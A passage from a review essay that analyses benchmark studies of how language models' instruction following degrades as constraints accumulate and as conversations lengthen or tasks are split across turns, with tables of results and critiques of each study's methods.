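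Vasileva likewise found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent within a reply, but each constraint became harder to meet as more were added. The average success rate per constraint followed 72.0% × 0.922<sup>*k*−1</sup> for *k* constraints, so each added constraint cut that rate by about 8%. Across models, the factor ranged from 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus. Part of that range came from the test conditions, since DeepSeek's factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877 in a follow-up that gave it more room to write.

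Some instructions do clash. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested 231 pairs of instructions and set aside 15 that no reply could satisfy. They report that about 12% of the remaining pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if the failures were independent, although this estimate lies just outside their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. One model never combined exactly five bullet points with a section headed "Assumptions", although a reply can do both.

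Their results on larger sets are stronger evidence against the simple formula. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini all followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. Given twenty instructions, they followed 60%, 43% and 20% of them, respectively. Some of the random sets contained instructions that could not both be followed, so no model could have scored 100%, but that alone does not explain the large gaps between them. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) found a similar split in a smaller test. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 99% with one formatting rule to 47.5% with all five, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 100% to 83.3%. Evidently, a model's accuracy with one instruction is a poor guide to how steeply its accuracy falls as more are added.

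In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found a far steeper decline than compounding would produce. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a word-count range, a set closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 93.8% of its essays with 10 rules. If its chance of meeting each rule had stayed the same, compounding would have lowered that to 88% with 20 rules, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80. The actual results were 75.0% with 20 rules, 23.8% with 40 and 0% with 80. The extra rules were mostly simple ones about single words, but a short essay has limited room for them, so they probably made each other harder to meet.

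gpt-oss-120b's fall below the compounding prediction is not by itself a sign of forgetting, because Sonnet 5 fell much further below it when every rule was in the same prompt.

Steep declines of this kind can also disappear over the range of a test. In the IFScale test, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), 20 models were each asked to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500.

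*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes how Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. Three of the original models produced much the same curves as before. Newer models included all 500 words, so the curve between 10 and 500 words had gone flat in about a year. Arize therefore enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

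IFScale's scoring is lenient, however, because it counts the share of words included rather than the share of perfect reports. A report with 99% of 5,000 words is missing about 50 of them and would get zero under all-or-nothing scoring. By the formula for *H*, a model would need to get each word right 99.86% of the time to include all 500 words in half of its reports.

The kind of instruction matters at least as much as the scoring. Vasileva's test also included GPT-5.5, which did better than any other model but met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. As constraints were added, compliance held up well for those that need no further attention once met, such as including a required word. It fell fastest for those the model had to track throughout the reply, such as a word count. The rule about Friday afternoon is closer to a word count, because every session added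 to the timetable is another chance to break it.

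## Standing instructions tested over long conversations

The model has to keep following the rule about Friday afternoon while the conversation moves on to speakers, workshops and caterers. SEQUOR, a 50-turn benchmark by Canaverde and colleagues, tests whether models follow standing instructions like this one.

Canaverde and colleagues extracted the constraints from a public collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. They discarded any that models tend to follow unprompted, that suit too few tasks, or that three judging models disagreed about too often. The 1,446 that remained include "Don't use any pronouns" and "Always use emoticons in replies". The questions come from 200 invented people going about their day, and none depends on the answer to an earlier one.

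The benchmark runs these 200 sets of questions under seven schedules, which makes 1,400 conversations. In two schedules, the user gives either one constraint or three at the start. In two others, the user replaces the constraint every five or ten turns, and in another two, the user adds one every five or ten turns until there are three. The last schedule mixes additions and replacements at random.

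A judging model, gpt-oss-120b, checks each reply without seeing the rest of the conversation, so a long transcript can't confuse it. When tested on replies with known answers, it wrongly failed 11.5% of those that complied and passed 0.7% of those that didn't. The reported accuracies are therefore probably a little too low at every depth.

### One constraint for fifty turns

Averaged over 11 models, accuracy fell from the first turn to the last by 26 points with one constraint, by 38 with three constraints from the start, and by 63 when the user added constraints along the way. The paper writes these losses as percentages, but they are percentage points. Each schedule had 200 conversations, so each conversation counts for half a point, and nearly all the losses in the paper's results are multiples of 0.5.

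The table shows the points lost between turn 1 and turn 50 for the best model overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and for the three families tested at more than one size.

| Model | One constraint | Three at once | Replaced every 10 turns | Added every 10 turns | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 71.5 | 34.0 |
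| Qwen3-30B | 15.0 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 65.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.0 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 78.5 | 30.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.5 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 67.5 | 32.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |

Even Gemini ended below 60% with three constraints to follow, whether they came together or one at a time. With a single constraint, GLM-4.7-Flash lost the least, 4.5 points.

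Size made little difference when there was only one constraint. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B (though it uses only 22 billion of them per token), and it lost slightly more. The two gpt-oss models lost about the same. Gemma 3 improved a lot from 4 to 12 billion parameters but no further at 27 billion. Gaps of less than about ten points between two models could easily be due to chance, so these results don't show that larger models are worse. But if the losses came from a capacity limit that eases as models grow, the largest Qwen model should have had a clear advantage, and there is no sign of one.

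When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, SEQUOR's software dropped the oldest messages, including the one with the constraint, which could have spoiled the comparison. Most of the windows hold between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and the average conversation with one constraint used 41,000. The model most at risk was gpt-oss-120b, which wrote so much that its conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, give or take 50,000, against a window of 131,072. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of them lost the constraint before the end, which could explain a good part of that model's 35.5 points.

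It can't explain the general pattern. Gemma 3 4B lost 54.5 points in conversations that averaged 27,000 tokens. In the mixed schedule, where every active constraint is at most 15 turns old and conversations are about half as long, gpt-oss-120b still lost 41 points.

The replacement schedules make it unlikely that accuracy falls just because later questions are harder. When the user replaced the old constraint with a new one at turn 11, 21, 31 or 41, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. So despite the longer transcript, models can follow an instruction at turn 41 as well as at turn 1 if the user has just stated it.

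Replacing a constraint may make the next decline faster, though. Canaverde and colleagues note that accuracy often fell more steeply after a replacement than after the first turn. In the ten-turn schedule, average accuracy ended 23 points below its starting level, even though the last constraint had been in force for only ten turns. With a single constraint throughout, accuracy fell 26 points over fifty turns. One possible reason for the faster decline is that the withdrawn constraints still influence the model. In *StateWise*, however, the rate of lapses into withdrawn constraints stayed flat at 9% to 13% as conversations got longer, while compliance with the active ones declined steadily.

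### Shorter conversations

In shorter conversations, adding turns can have no effect on how well models follow instructions. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently varied the number of constraints on the form of the reply (one to three) and the length of the conversation (four to ten turns). Across 14 models, the share of constraints satisfied showed no trend with length. Models followed constraints from the opening message as often as those the user stated just before the final reply.

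The models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the share of individual constraints they met barely changed. If failures were independent, the pass rate with three constraints would be about 4%. The actual rate is probably higher because some of the constraints are much easier than others.

Two features of the design may hide a loss that SEQUOR would detect. The shortest conversation has four turns, so the test can't show any drop before that. The tested model also wrote only the last reply, while GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier ones, so a model that drifts by copying its own earlier lapses would have none to copy.

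There is some evidence of an early drop. Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, told models to answer in at most five sentences, let the conversation wander, and then asked for something that invites a long answer, such as the rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. In a control, the rule and a question of this kind came in one message. Averaged over nine models, accuracy was 76% in the control and 40% after a conversation. It was already 40% in five-turn conversations, and at longer lengths it moved between 15% and 38% without a steady trend. (Myung mentions a peak of 96% at ten turns, but that figure belongs to a different task, choosing the right tool.)

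In this test, larger models did keep the rule better. GPT-4o fell from 96% to 63%, keeping 66% of its initial score, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 93% to 24%, keeping 26%. Qwen3 kept 38% at 4 billion parameters, 33% at 8 billion and 59% at 32 billion. The final question may explain the difference from SEQUOR. It strongly encourages breaking the rule, and resisting that could require an ability that everyday questions don't.

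ComplexIF also has some of the more recent results, though Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on constraints of form, meeting all of them in 48.4% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on a separate set of less mechanical instructions, such as those about tone and audience. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 14.8% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 27 billion. Letting the 27-billion-parameter model reason before answering helped about twice as much, raising its accuracy from 22.3% to 37.6%. Because accuracy didn't fall with length, these gains can't show whether reasoning helps a model keep following an old instruction.

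### Prohibitions and required actions

Models may not follow requirements and prohibitions equally well as a conversation lengthens. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a simulated debugging job and eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. Each model received the rules at turn 2. At one of six depths between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and software checked it against all eight rules. The number of rules and the final request were therefore the same at every depth.

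Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. The first two figures are the headline result for compliance with prohibitions, although they cover only one rule in one model. Compliance with requirements held at 100%. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but it obeyed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time.

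Results for other models were mixed. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but its compliance with every other prohibition stayed at 90% or above. Nvidia's Nemotron rose and fell on bullet points without a clear trend. Gemma 4 31B obeyed all eight rules in every trial of the basic version. Requirements didn't always persist either, as Qwen 3.5 ended its report with a compulsory tag in fewer than half of the trials at every depth. For the remaining eight models, the study recorded only whether a report broke any rule.

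The statistical evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 4,416 trials. In the basic version, every trial follows the same script and uses the same mock data. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes their output nearly repeatable. The 30 trials at each depth are therefore closer to 30 repeats of one conversation than to 30 different ones.

Gamage attributes the decay to attention, which the growing transcript spreads more thinly, but part of the experiment counts against length alone as the cause. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens of text, increased violations in most models. Gamage also tested two of these models with slightly longer neutral descriptions, which accounted for 38% of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. If length alone weakened the rules, the neutral descriptions should have increased violations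 as much as the tool descriptions did.

Imitation is another possible explanation, which Gamage could not separate from attention. A model that has put the incident number in ten replies can copy those replies, but avoiding bullet points leaves no visible example to copy. An instruction's prominence may also matter, as *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of six dialogue skills, lists the decay of inconspicuous constraints among the three main causes of error.

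Gemma 4's near-perfect record is perhaps the most useful result for judging whether forgetting is structural. Its predecessor Gemma 3 27B, a model of similar size, lost 40 points on single constraints in SEQUOR. The comparison is loose because the tests differ in rules and length. Still, at least one mid-sized model can follow eight rules for 25 turns, so decline over that range is not inevitable for language models.

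### Requirements that grow or change

Real users usually change their requirements over fifty turns. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents EvolIF, a benchmark in which simulated users switch topics, return to old ones, and add, change or drop constraints. Each of the 150 conversations continues until the model fails three turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every constraint in 14.1 of them. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the ten models by several measures, lasted 7.9 turns and met every constraint in 3.9.

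More capable models sustain these conversations longer, but it is hard to tell why. A model could last longer because it remembers old constraints, or because it fails less often at any task and so rarely fails three times in a row. EvolIF changes the load throughout the conversation, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with length at a constant load, and none of its ten models are different sizes of the same family.

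The stopping rule causes some of the patterns in the results. Jia and colleagues point to steep losses of conversations around turns 4 and 11 as signs of a shared limit on complexity, but no conversation can end before turn 3, so a drop soon afterwards is partly built in. They also report that no model recovered from more than 30% of its failures. Every conversation that ends includes two failures that the model could not have recovered from, because another failure had to follow. GPT-5 failed only about five times per conversation, so recovering from all its other failures would still have given it a recovery rate of only about 50%.

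In programming conversations, the same tests can be rerun as requests accumulate. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, asked six models to write 542 short Python functions and then change each one seven times. The requests always came in the same order, starting with checks for invalid input, then support for more types of input, then caching. After every turn, software reran the tests for the original function. The score therefore covers only the original requirements, although the code has to satisfy more as the conversation continues.

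All six models passed a smaller share of tests at the end than at the start. The share fell from 90.2% to 72.4% for GPT-4o, from 87.6% to 75.8% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 76.1% to 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the functions lost some behaviour that had worked.

GPT-4o lost 14.3 of its 17.8 points on the first two changes. It lost only 1.1 over the next four turns, while its programs grew from 28 to 79 lines. This timing doesn't look like gradual forgetting. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning fell to 24.7% at turn three but was back at 56.8% by turn six, so it had not permanently forgotten the original function's purpose.

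Ma and colleagues also classified 384 failures by hand. In 55.7% of them, the new code conflicted with older requirements, and in 21.1% the model had lost track of earlier context. In one common conflict, a new check for invalid input rejected input the function used to accept. The only remedy that helped all six models was to rerun the tests after each change and, when the score dropped, give the model one more attempt from the last working version. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Reminding the models of earlier requests did not help consistently, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem.

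### Sixty turns without a standing instruction

In *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026), small models appear to lose accuracy as the conversation lengthens, while some large ones improve at first. Each model follows a stream of speech or text for up to 60 turns, about half an hour, and decides at each turn whether the user needs help. The user states no rule, so the test measures the model's judgement over a long transcript rather than whether it follows a standing instruction. The score averages accuracy on turns that call for help and accuracy on turns that don't, so a model that always stayed silent would get 50%.

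Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% in the first four turns and 89.2% in turns 9 to 12, which the paper describes as a warm-up effect, then dropped to 70.8% by the end. Most of the early gain came from speaking up more often, which raised its accuracy on turns that called for help and lowered it on turns that didn't. GPT-5-Mini instead came to speak up too rarely, and by the end it missed about half of the needs.

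The data barely support the paper's conclusion that smaller models decline more clearly. GPT-5-Mini lost 16.4 points, while the smaller GPT-5-Nano lost 13.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 7.5, half as many as Gemini 3 Flash, but it started at 56.2% and had little room to fall. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Flash, which also started near 60%, ended slightly higher than they began.

Training made a bigger difference than size did in any of these comparisons. IntentFlow, which Xie and colleagues built from Qwen3-30B, fell from 86.1% to 81.8%, while the original Qwen3-30B fell from 63.4% to 53.6%. IntentFlow also had a separate memory system, so training may account for only part of the difference.

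### What a growing load hides

SEQUOR makes it possible to estimate how much of a decline under growing load comes from the extra constraints alone. Suppose a model meets a single constraint with probability *a* at turn 1 and *b* at turn 50. With one constraint throughout, it loses *a* − *b*. If the user has added two more by turn 50 and the model meets each of the three independently with probability *b*, it loses

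*a* − *b*<sup>3</sup> = (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *b*<sup>3</sup>)

The second bracket is the drop from having three constraints instead of one. It reaches its maximum of 38.5 points when *b* is about 58%.

When users added a constraint every ten turns, the models tested in SEQUOR lost between 24 and 59 points more than they did with a single constraint. Seven of the 11 models lost at most 39 points more, and compounding could account for nearly all of their extra loss without any additional forgetting. The clearest exceptions are Qwen3-30B, at 50.5 points, and Qwen3-4B, at 59.

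Testing models only with a growing number of constraints can make a larger model's memory look better than a smaller one's when it isn't. When constraints were added over time, Qwen3-4B lost 71.5 points and Qwen3-235B lost 50, but the smaller model retained a single constraint just as well. The larger model was better at handling several constraints at once, or at fitting new ones in with the old. In all three families, the largest model lost less than the smallest when constraints accumulated, but only Gemma 3 showed a clear gain from size with a single constraint.

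Compounding doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. From turn 21 onwards, models given three constraints one at a time had lower average accuracy than models given all three at the start, even though both had the same number to follow. The constraints given one at a time were also more recent, which should have helped if the main problem were distance from the instruction. One possible cause is that the transcript contains ten or twenty replies the model wrote when it had fewer constraints, and these serve as examples that don't follow the later ones.

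Models in SEQUOR lost an average of 26 points at constant load. This is better evidence that something besides rising difficulty contributes to the decline than DRIFT-Bench's steeper curves, which all come from growing loads. It is also evidence against attributing the whole problem to model size, since the losses ranged from 4.5 to 54.5 points and often had little to do with size.

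## The same task given in one message or over several turns

SEQUOR compares a model's fiftieth reply with its first, but the two replies answer different questions, which could itself affect accuracy. A matched design gives the model the same task in one message and over several turns, so any gap in accuracy must come from how the task is presented.

### How to split a task

Laban and colleagues illustrate the design with a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the *full* condition, the model gets all of this in one message and must work out how long Jay will take (five hours). In the *split* condition, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplies the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. The *concatenated* condition puts the same fragments into one message as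 a bulleted list. If a model solves the list but fails in the conversation, the rewording did not cause the failure.

The model has six tasks: solving arithmetic problems and writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, choosing whichever fragment best fits the conversation and rephrasing it slightly. The researchers dropped any problem where accuracy with the list was below 80% of accuracy with the original wording, and they checked the rest by hand. Most conversations stayed under 8,000 tokens, so the model's input still contained everything the user had said.

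The scoring favours the split condition, because the model can answer at every turn and gets credit for its best answer, whereas it gets only one attempt when the whole task comes in one message. The measured loss is therefore probably a little smaller than the true loss.

### What fifteen models lost

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each problem in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. With the list, models scored on average 95% as well as with the original message. In split conversations they scored 61% as well, a relative loss of 39% (equivalent to a fall from 90% to 55%). Every model did worse on every task. ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, named the study an Outstanding Paper.

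Model size made little difference. When the task was spread over several turns, Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its single-message score and Llama 3.3 70B kept 64.2%. GPT-4o-mini kept 56.2% and GPT-4o 57.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 65.9% and Claude 3 Haiku 52.4%, but that gap may reflect the year of development between them.

Reasoning before answering didn't help either, though the evidence comes from only two early reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 kept 64.1% and DeepSeek-R1 60.8%, both close to the average. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, and on five of the six tasks longer replies were associated with lower scores. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said.

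Most of the loss also comes with the second message, whereas one might expect gradual forgetting to build up turn by turn. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were given 31 problems in versions split into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's score in a poor run (the tenth percentile) fell from 81 with one message to 38 with two and 19 with eight. Its score in a good run was 100 with one message, 87 with two and 90 with eight. However, all 31 problems were complicated enough to split into eight pieces, so even the two-piece versions left a lot out of the first message.

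### Good runs and bad runs

The same model often solves a split problem in one run and fails it in the next. Laban and colleagues therefore measure both *aptitude*, the model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs of a problem, and *unreliability*, the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the tasks lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 83 to 71 in its good runs and from 70 to 20 in its bad runs.

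"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" concludes that models mostly lose reliability and keep their aptitude. Its figures do show that models can solve many split problems at least some of the time. But the distinction between aptitude and reliability is less informative here because four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. With percentiles calculated in the usual way, a problem gets an aptitude of 100 if at least two of its ten runs pass, and an unreliability of 100 if between two and eight pass. A model that drops from ten passes to eight therefore gets the same scores as one that drops to two, and neither seems to have lost any aptitude. A model that forgot a requirement at random in half of its conversations would also produce the same pattern as one that guessed wrongly in half of them.

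Setting the temperature to zero made single-message answers much more consistent but hardly helped in split conversations, where unreliability stayed at around 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues attribute this to small early differences that grow as the conversation continues.

### Repeating what the user said

On the four pass-or-fail tasks, Laban and colleagues also tried two ways of repeating the user's earlier messages, much as DRIFT-Bench's ledger repeats constraints. In one, the user repeats all previous fragments at every turn and adds the new one. In the other, the conversation runs as usual, and if the model still hasn't solved the problem, the user sends a final message saying so and listing every requirement.

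| Model | Full | Concatenated | Split | Repeated every turn | Restated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Repeating the fragments every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Listing them in a final message recovered 44% and 52%, respectively. A real user couldn't rely on the second method because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

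After the final list, GPT-4o has every requirement in the latest message, just as in the concatenated condition, and it has already had several chances to succeed. It still scores 14 points lower than in that condition. Distance from the requirements can't explain this gap, so something else in the conversation must be lowering accuracy.

The most likely cause of the lower accuracy is the model's own earlier answers. On Python and arithmetic problems, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9%, while those that waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4%. The experiment did not control when models answered, so some of that difference may reflect the problems or the models involved. But correct programs were also 27% longer after a split conversation than after a single message, and correct database queries were 14% longer, which suggests that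 models added to an early guess instead of starting again.

Translation is an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they had the whole text. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without making the earlier part wrong. Spreading a task over several messages therefore isn't harmful in itself, but it seems to lower accuracy when new information requires the model to revise what it has already written.

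### Newer models

The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models by February 2026 and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. This account is second-hand, and the project's own page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, gives only the original figure. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new loss as the gap between the split and concatenated conditions, whereas the original 39% was the gap between split and full. Compared with the concatenated condition, the older models lost roughly 36%.

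*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) presents Intent-Eval, a benchmark that reuses 414 of Laban's problems in code, databases, tool calls and arithmetic. It covers eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a few small, older ones. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when the user split it over several turns.

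Those models kept 60% of their single-message accuracy, almost the same as the 61% from 2025. The comparison is rough, because Intent-Eval evaluates only the final reply and leaves out the two tasks with graded scores. It also has no concatenated condition, so the loss it measures includes any effect of rewording. Still, these results give no sign that the problem has nearly gone away.

### Discussion that leaves the task unchanged

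Intent-Eval also tests conversations that wander. In one problem, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the cost. The versions of the problem differ in what the user says after mentioning the four bags. In the *neutral* version, the user asks two questions about how the number of bags enters the calculation. In another, the user suggests two bags and then withdraws the suggestion. The answer is $300 in both. If the user goes ahead with the change, the answer becomes $150.

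The neutral questions lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points, to 51.0%. Accuracy was 47.4% after a rejected suggestion and 49.9% after an accepted one. Models scored 90.9% on the revised problems when the user stated them directly in one message, so the problems themselves weren't harder.

Rejected suggestions lower accuracy nearly as much in a single message as over several turns. When Chen and colleagues put the whole exchange into one message, with the suggestion and its withdrawal at the end, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, compared with 8.1 points over several turns. So most of the loss comes from having a discarded value in the text at all, rather than from spreading the exchange over several turns.

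Among replies that went wrong only after a rejection, 60% contained the rejected value. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, calculated a worker's earnings at $0.90 per task after the user had rejected that figure in favour of the original $0.80. A reply can mention the wrong value without using it, so 60% is an upper estimate of how often the value caused the error.

With four smaller models, Chen and colleagues repeated the neutral questions or the rejected suggestions up to four times. Both versions added eight user messages. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points in total with the neutral questions and by 20.8 with the rejected suggestions, so the number of turns can't account for most of the larger drop. In both versions, accuracy fell the most on average after the first exchange.

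### Code and database queries

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the eight models, rounded to whole percentages, first with the task in one message and then with it split across a conversation.

| Model | Code | Database | Tool calls | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 → 25 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 | 76 → 34 |
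| Qwen3-8B | 73 → 41 | 86 → 38 | 97 → 52 | 92 → 64 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92 → 76 | 93 → 42 | 98 → 40 | 97 → 70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95 → 81 | 93 → 43 | 96 → 49 | 98 → 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |

On coding tasks, stronger models are almost as accurate over several turns as in a single message. The two small, older models kept 56% of their single-message accuracy over several turns, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 97%. The eighth model scored 99% in both formats. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' recent work on coding assistants may be the reason. That would fit the idea that training on a particular kind of conversation matters more than general ability.

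The robustness can be fragile. Adding two neutral questions lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy in code from 88% to 58%, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost just one point. The questions concern the function's required name, and the grader rejects programs that use the wrong one, so some of Sonnet's failures may be code that works apart from the name.

Outside code, more capable models were little better at keeping their accuracy when a task was split over several turns. Across the other three tasks combined, Qwen3-8B kept 56% of its single-message accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 kept 55%. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 46%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B. On tool calls, Llama had the highest split score of the eight models, although it was the weakest overall.

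The database scores are oddly similar. Five of the eight models answered either 45 or 46 of the 107 questions correctly (42.1% or 43.0%). If each had an independent 42% chance on every question, their scores would typically differ from the average by about five percentage points. Scores were also close after a rejected suggestion, when the six stronger models all scored between 34.6% and 38.3%. The models probably answered mostly the same questions correctly, although Chen and colleagues don't report how far the correct answers overlap.

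A structural limit could produce this agreement between models, but so could the benchmark, since every model gets the same questions, the same simulated user and a grader that accepts only queries returning exactly the right result. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94.9% of Laban's database problems from the bulleted list, so the fragments contain enough information. The simulated user also rarely leaves anything out. In a manual check, 98.6% of the messages meant to convey a fragment did so properly.

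The list doesn't test how a model reads a terse follow-up sent on its own. The simulated user is deliberately brief and never points out that a query is wrong. If a message that narrows the original request looks like a new request, strong models may all misread it in the same way. A similar misreading could explain the tool-call results, since a model might reply to the latest message with only the newest call when the grader checks for the complete set. These are guesses, and reading the failed answers would be a way to check them.

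Models can score higher than 42%. Brief training on split conversations raised Gemma 4's score from 42% to 64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 51% in Laban's original test, which used more generous scoring. Strong models probably score alike because they share a default way of handling these conversations, so their uniform scores are weak evidence of a shared limit on what they can remember.

### Do models misunderstand the user?

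Liu and colleagues also blame a shared default. They accept that models do badly on split tasks but deny that the models have lost any ability. In their account, a model has to infer what the user wants and then carry it out. If *C* is the conversation so far, *I* a possible intention and *R* a response, then

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ<sub>*I*</sub> *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

The first factor on the right is the model's ability to do a task it has interpreted correctly, which single-message tests show to be high. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the second factor, the probability the model gives to each possible intention. When the user has said little, the model fills the gaps with what a typical user would want. They consider this a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and discourages evasive answers. Errors arise when the user means the next fragment as a correction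 and the model treats it as approval of its guess.

On this view, a larger model only gets better at guessing what the typical user wants. Liu and colleagues support this by noting that the models in Laban's study differed greatly in strength but lost a nearly constant proportion of their accuracy. They give the loss as about 60%, but that is the share of accuracy the models kept. The loss was about 40%, ranging from 34% to 50%, which still roughly supports their point about size.

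A bigger problem is their claim that the conversation lacks the information a model needs, which is true after the first message but not after the last. By then the user has supplied every fragment, and the concatenated condition shows that the fragments are enough. A model that guessed wrongly at the start could in principle discard its guess and work out the answer from the user's messages alone.

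Liu and colleagues' remedy does almost exactly this. A separate call to a language model, the *mediator*, reads the transcript and writes one complete request, which the assistant answers instead of the conversation. The mediator follows a few written rules, which another model derives by comparing failed split conversations with successful single-message versions of the same problems. Five problems of each type are enough to derive the rules. One rule is to collect details only from the user's messages and ignore the AI's replies.

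| Model | Full | Split | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered between 57% and 62% of the loss for each model. (For GPT-5.2, Liu and colleagues give a full average of 92.7%, but their four task scores average 91.1%.) Their version of the test also presents the fragments in a logical order, so jumbled requirements can't be what confuses the models.

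Liu and colleagues also tried two memory aids with GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation raised accuracy from 53.6% to 54.7%, and Mem0, a program that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5%. They conclude that remembering the facts isn't the main difficulty, which is plausible because the conversations were short and the facts were already in the model's input. The mediator both clarifies what the user wants and hides the assistant's earlier answers, so it is harder to tell from this experiment why it works.

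The results don't rule out a stronger model doing the mediator's job itself before it answers. GPT-5.2 evidently didn't, since it kept 53% of its full score, less than the 62% kept by the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. On Python tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2% to 39.4%, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna barely fell in Intent-Eval. The two tests differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that this weakness can change a good deal between model versions, at least in code.

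### Early guesses and lost commitments

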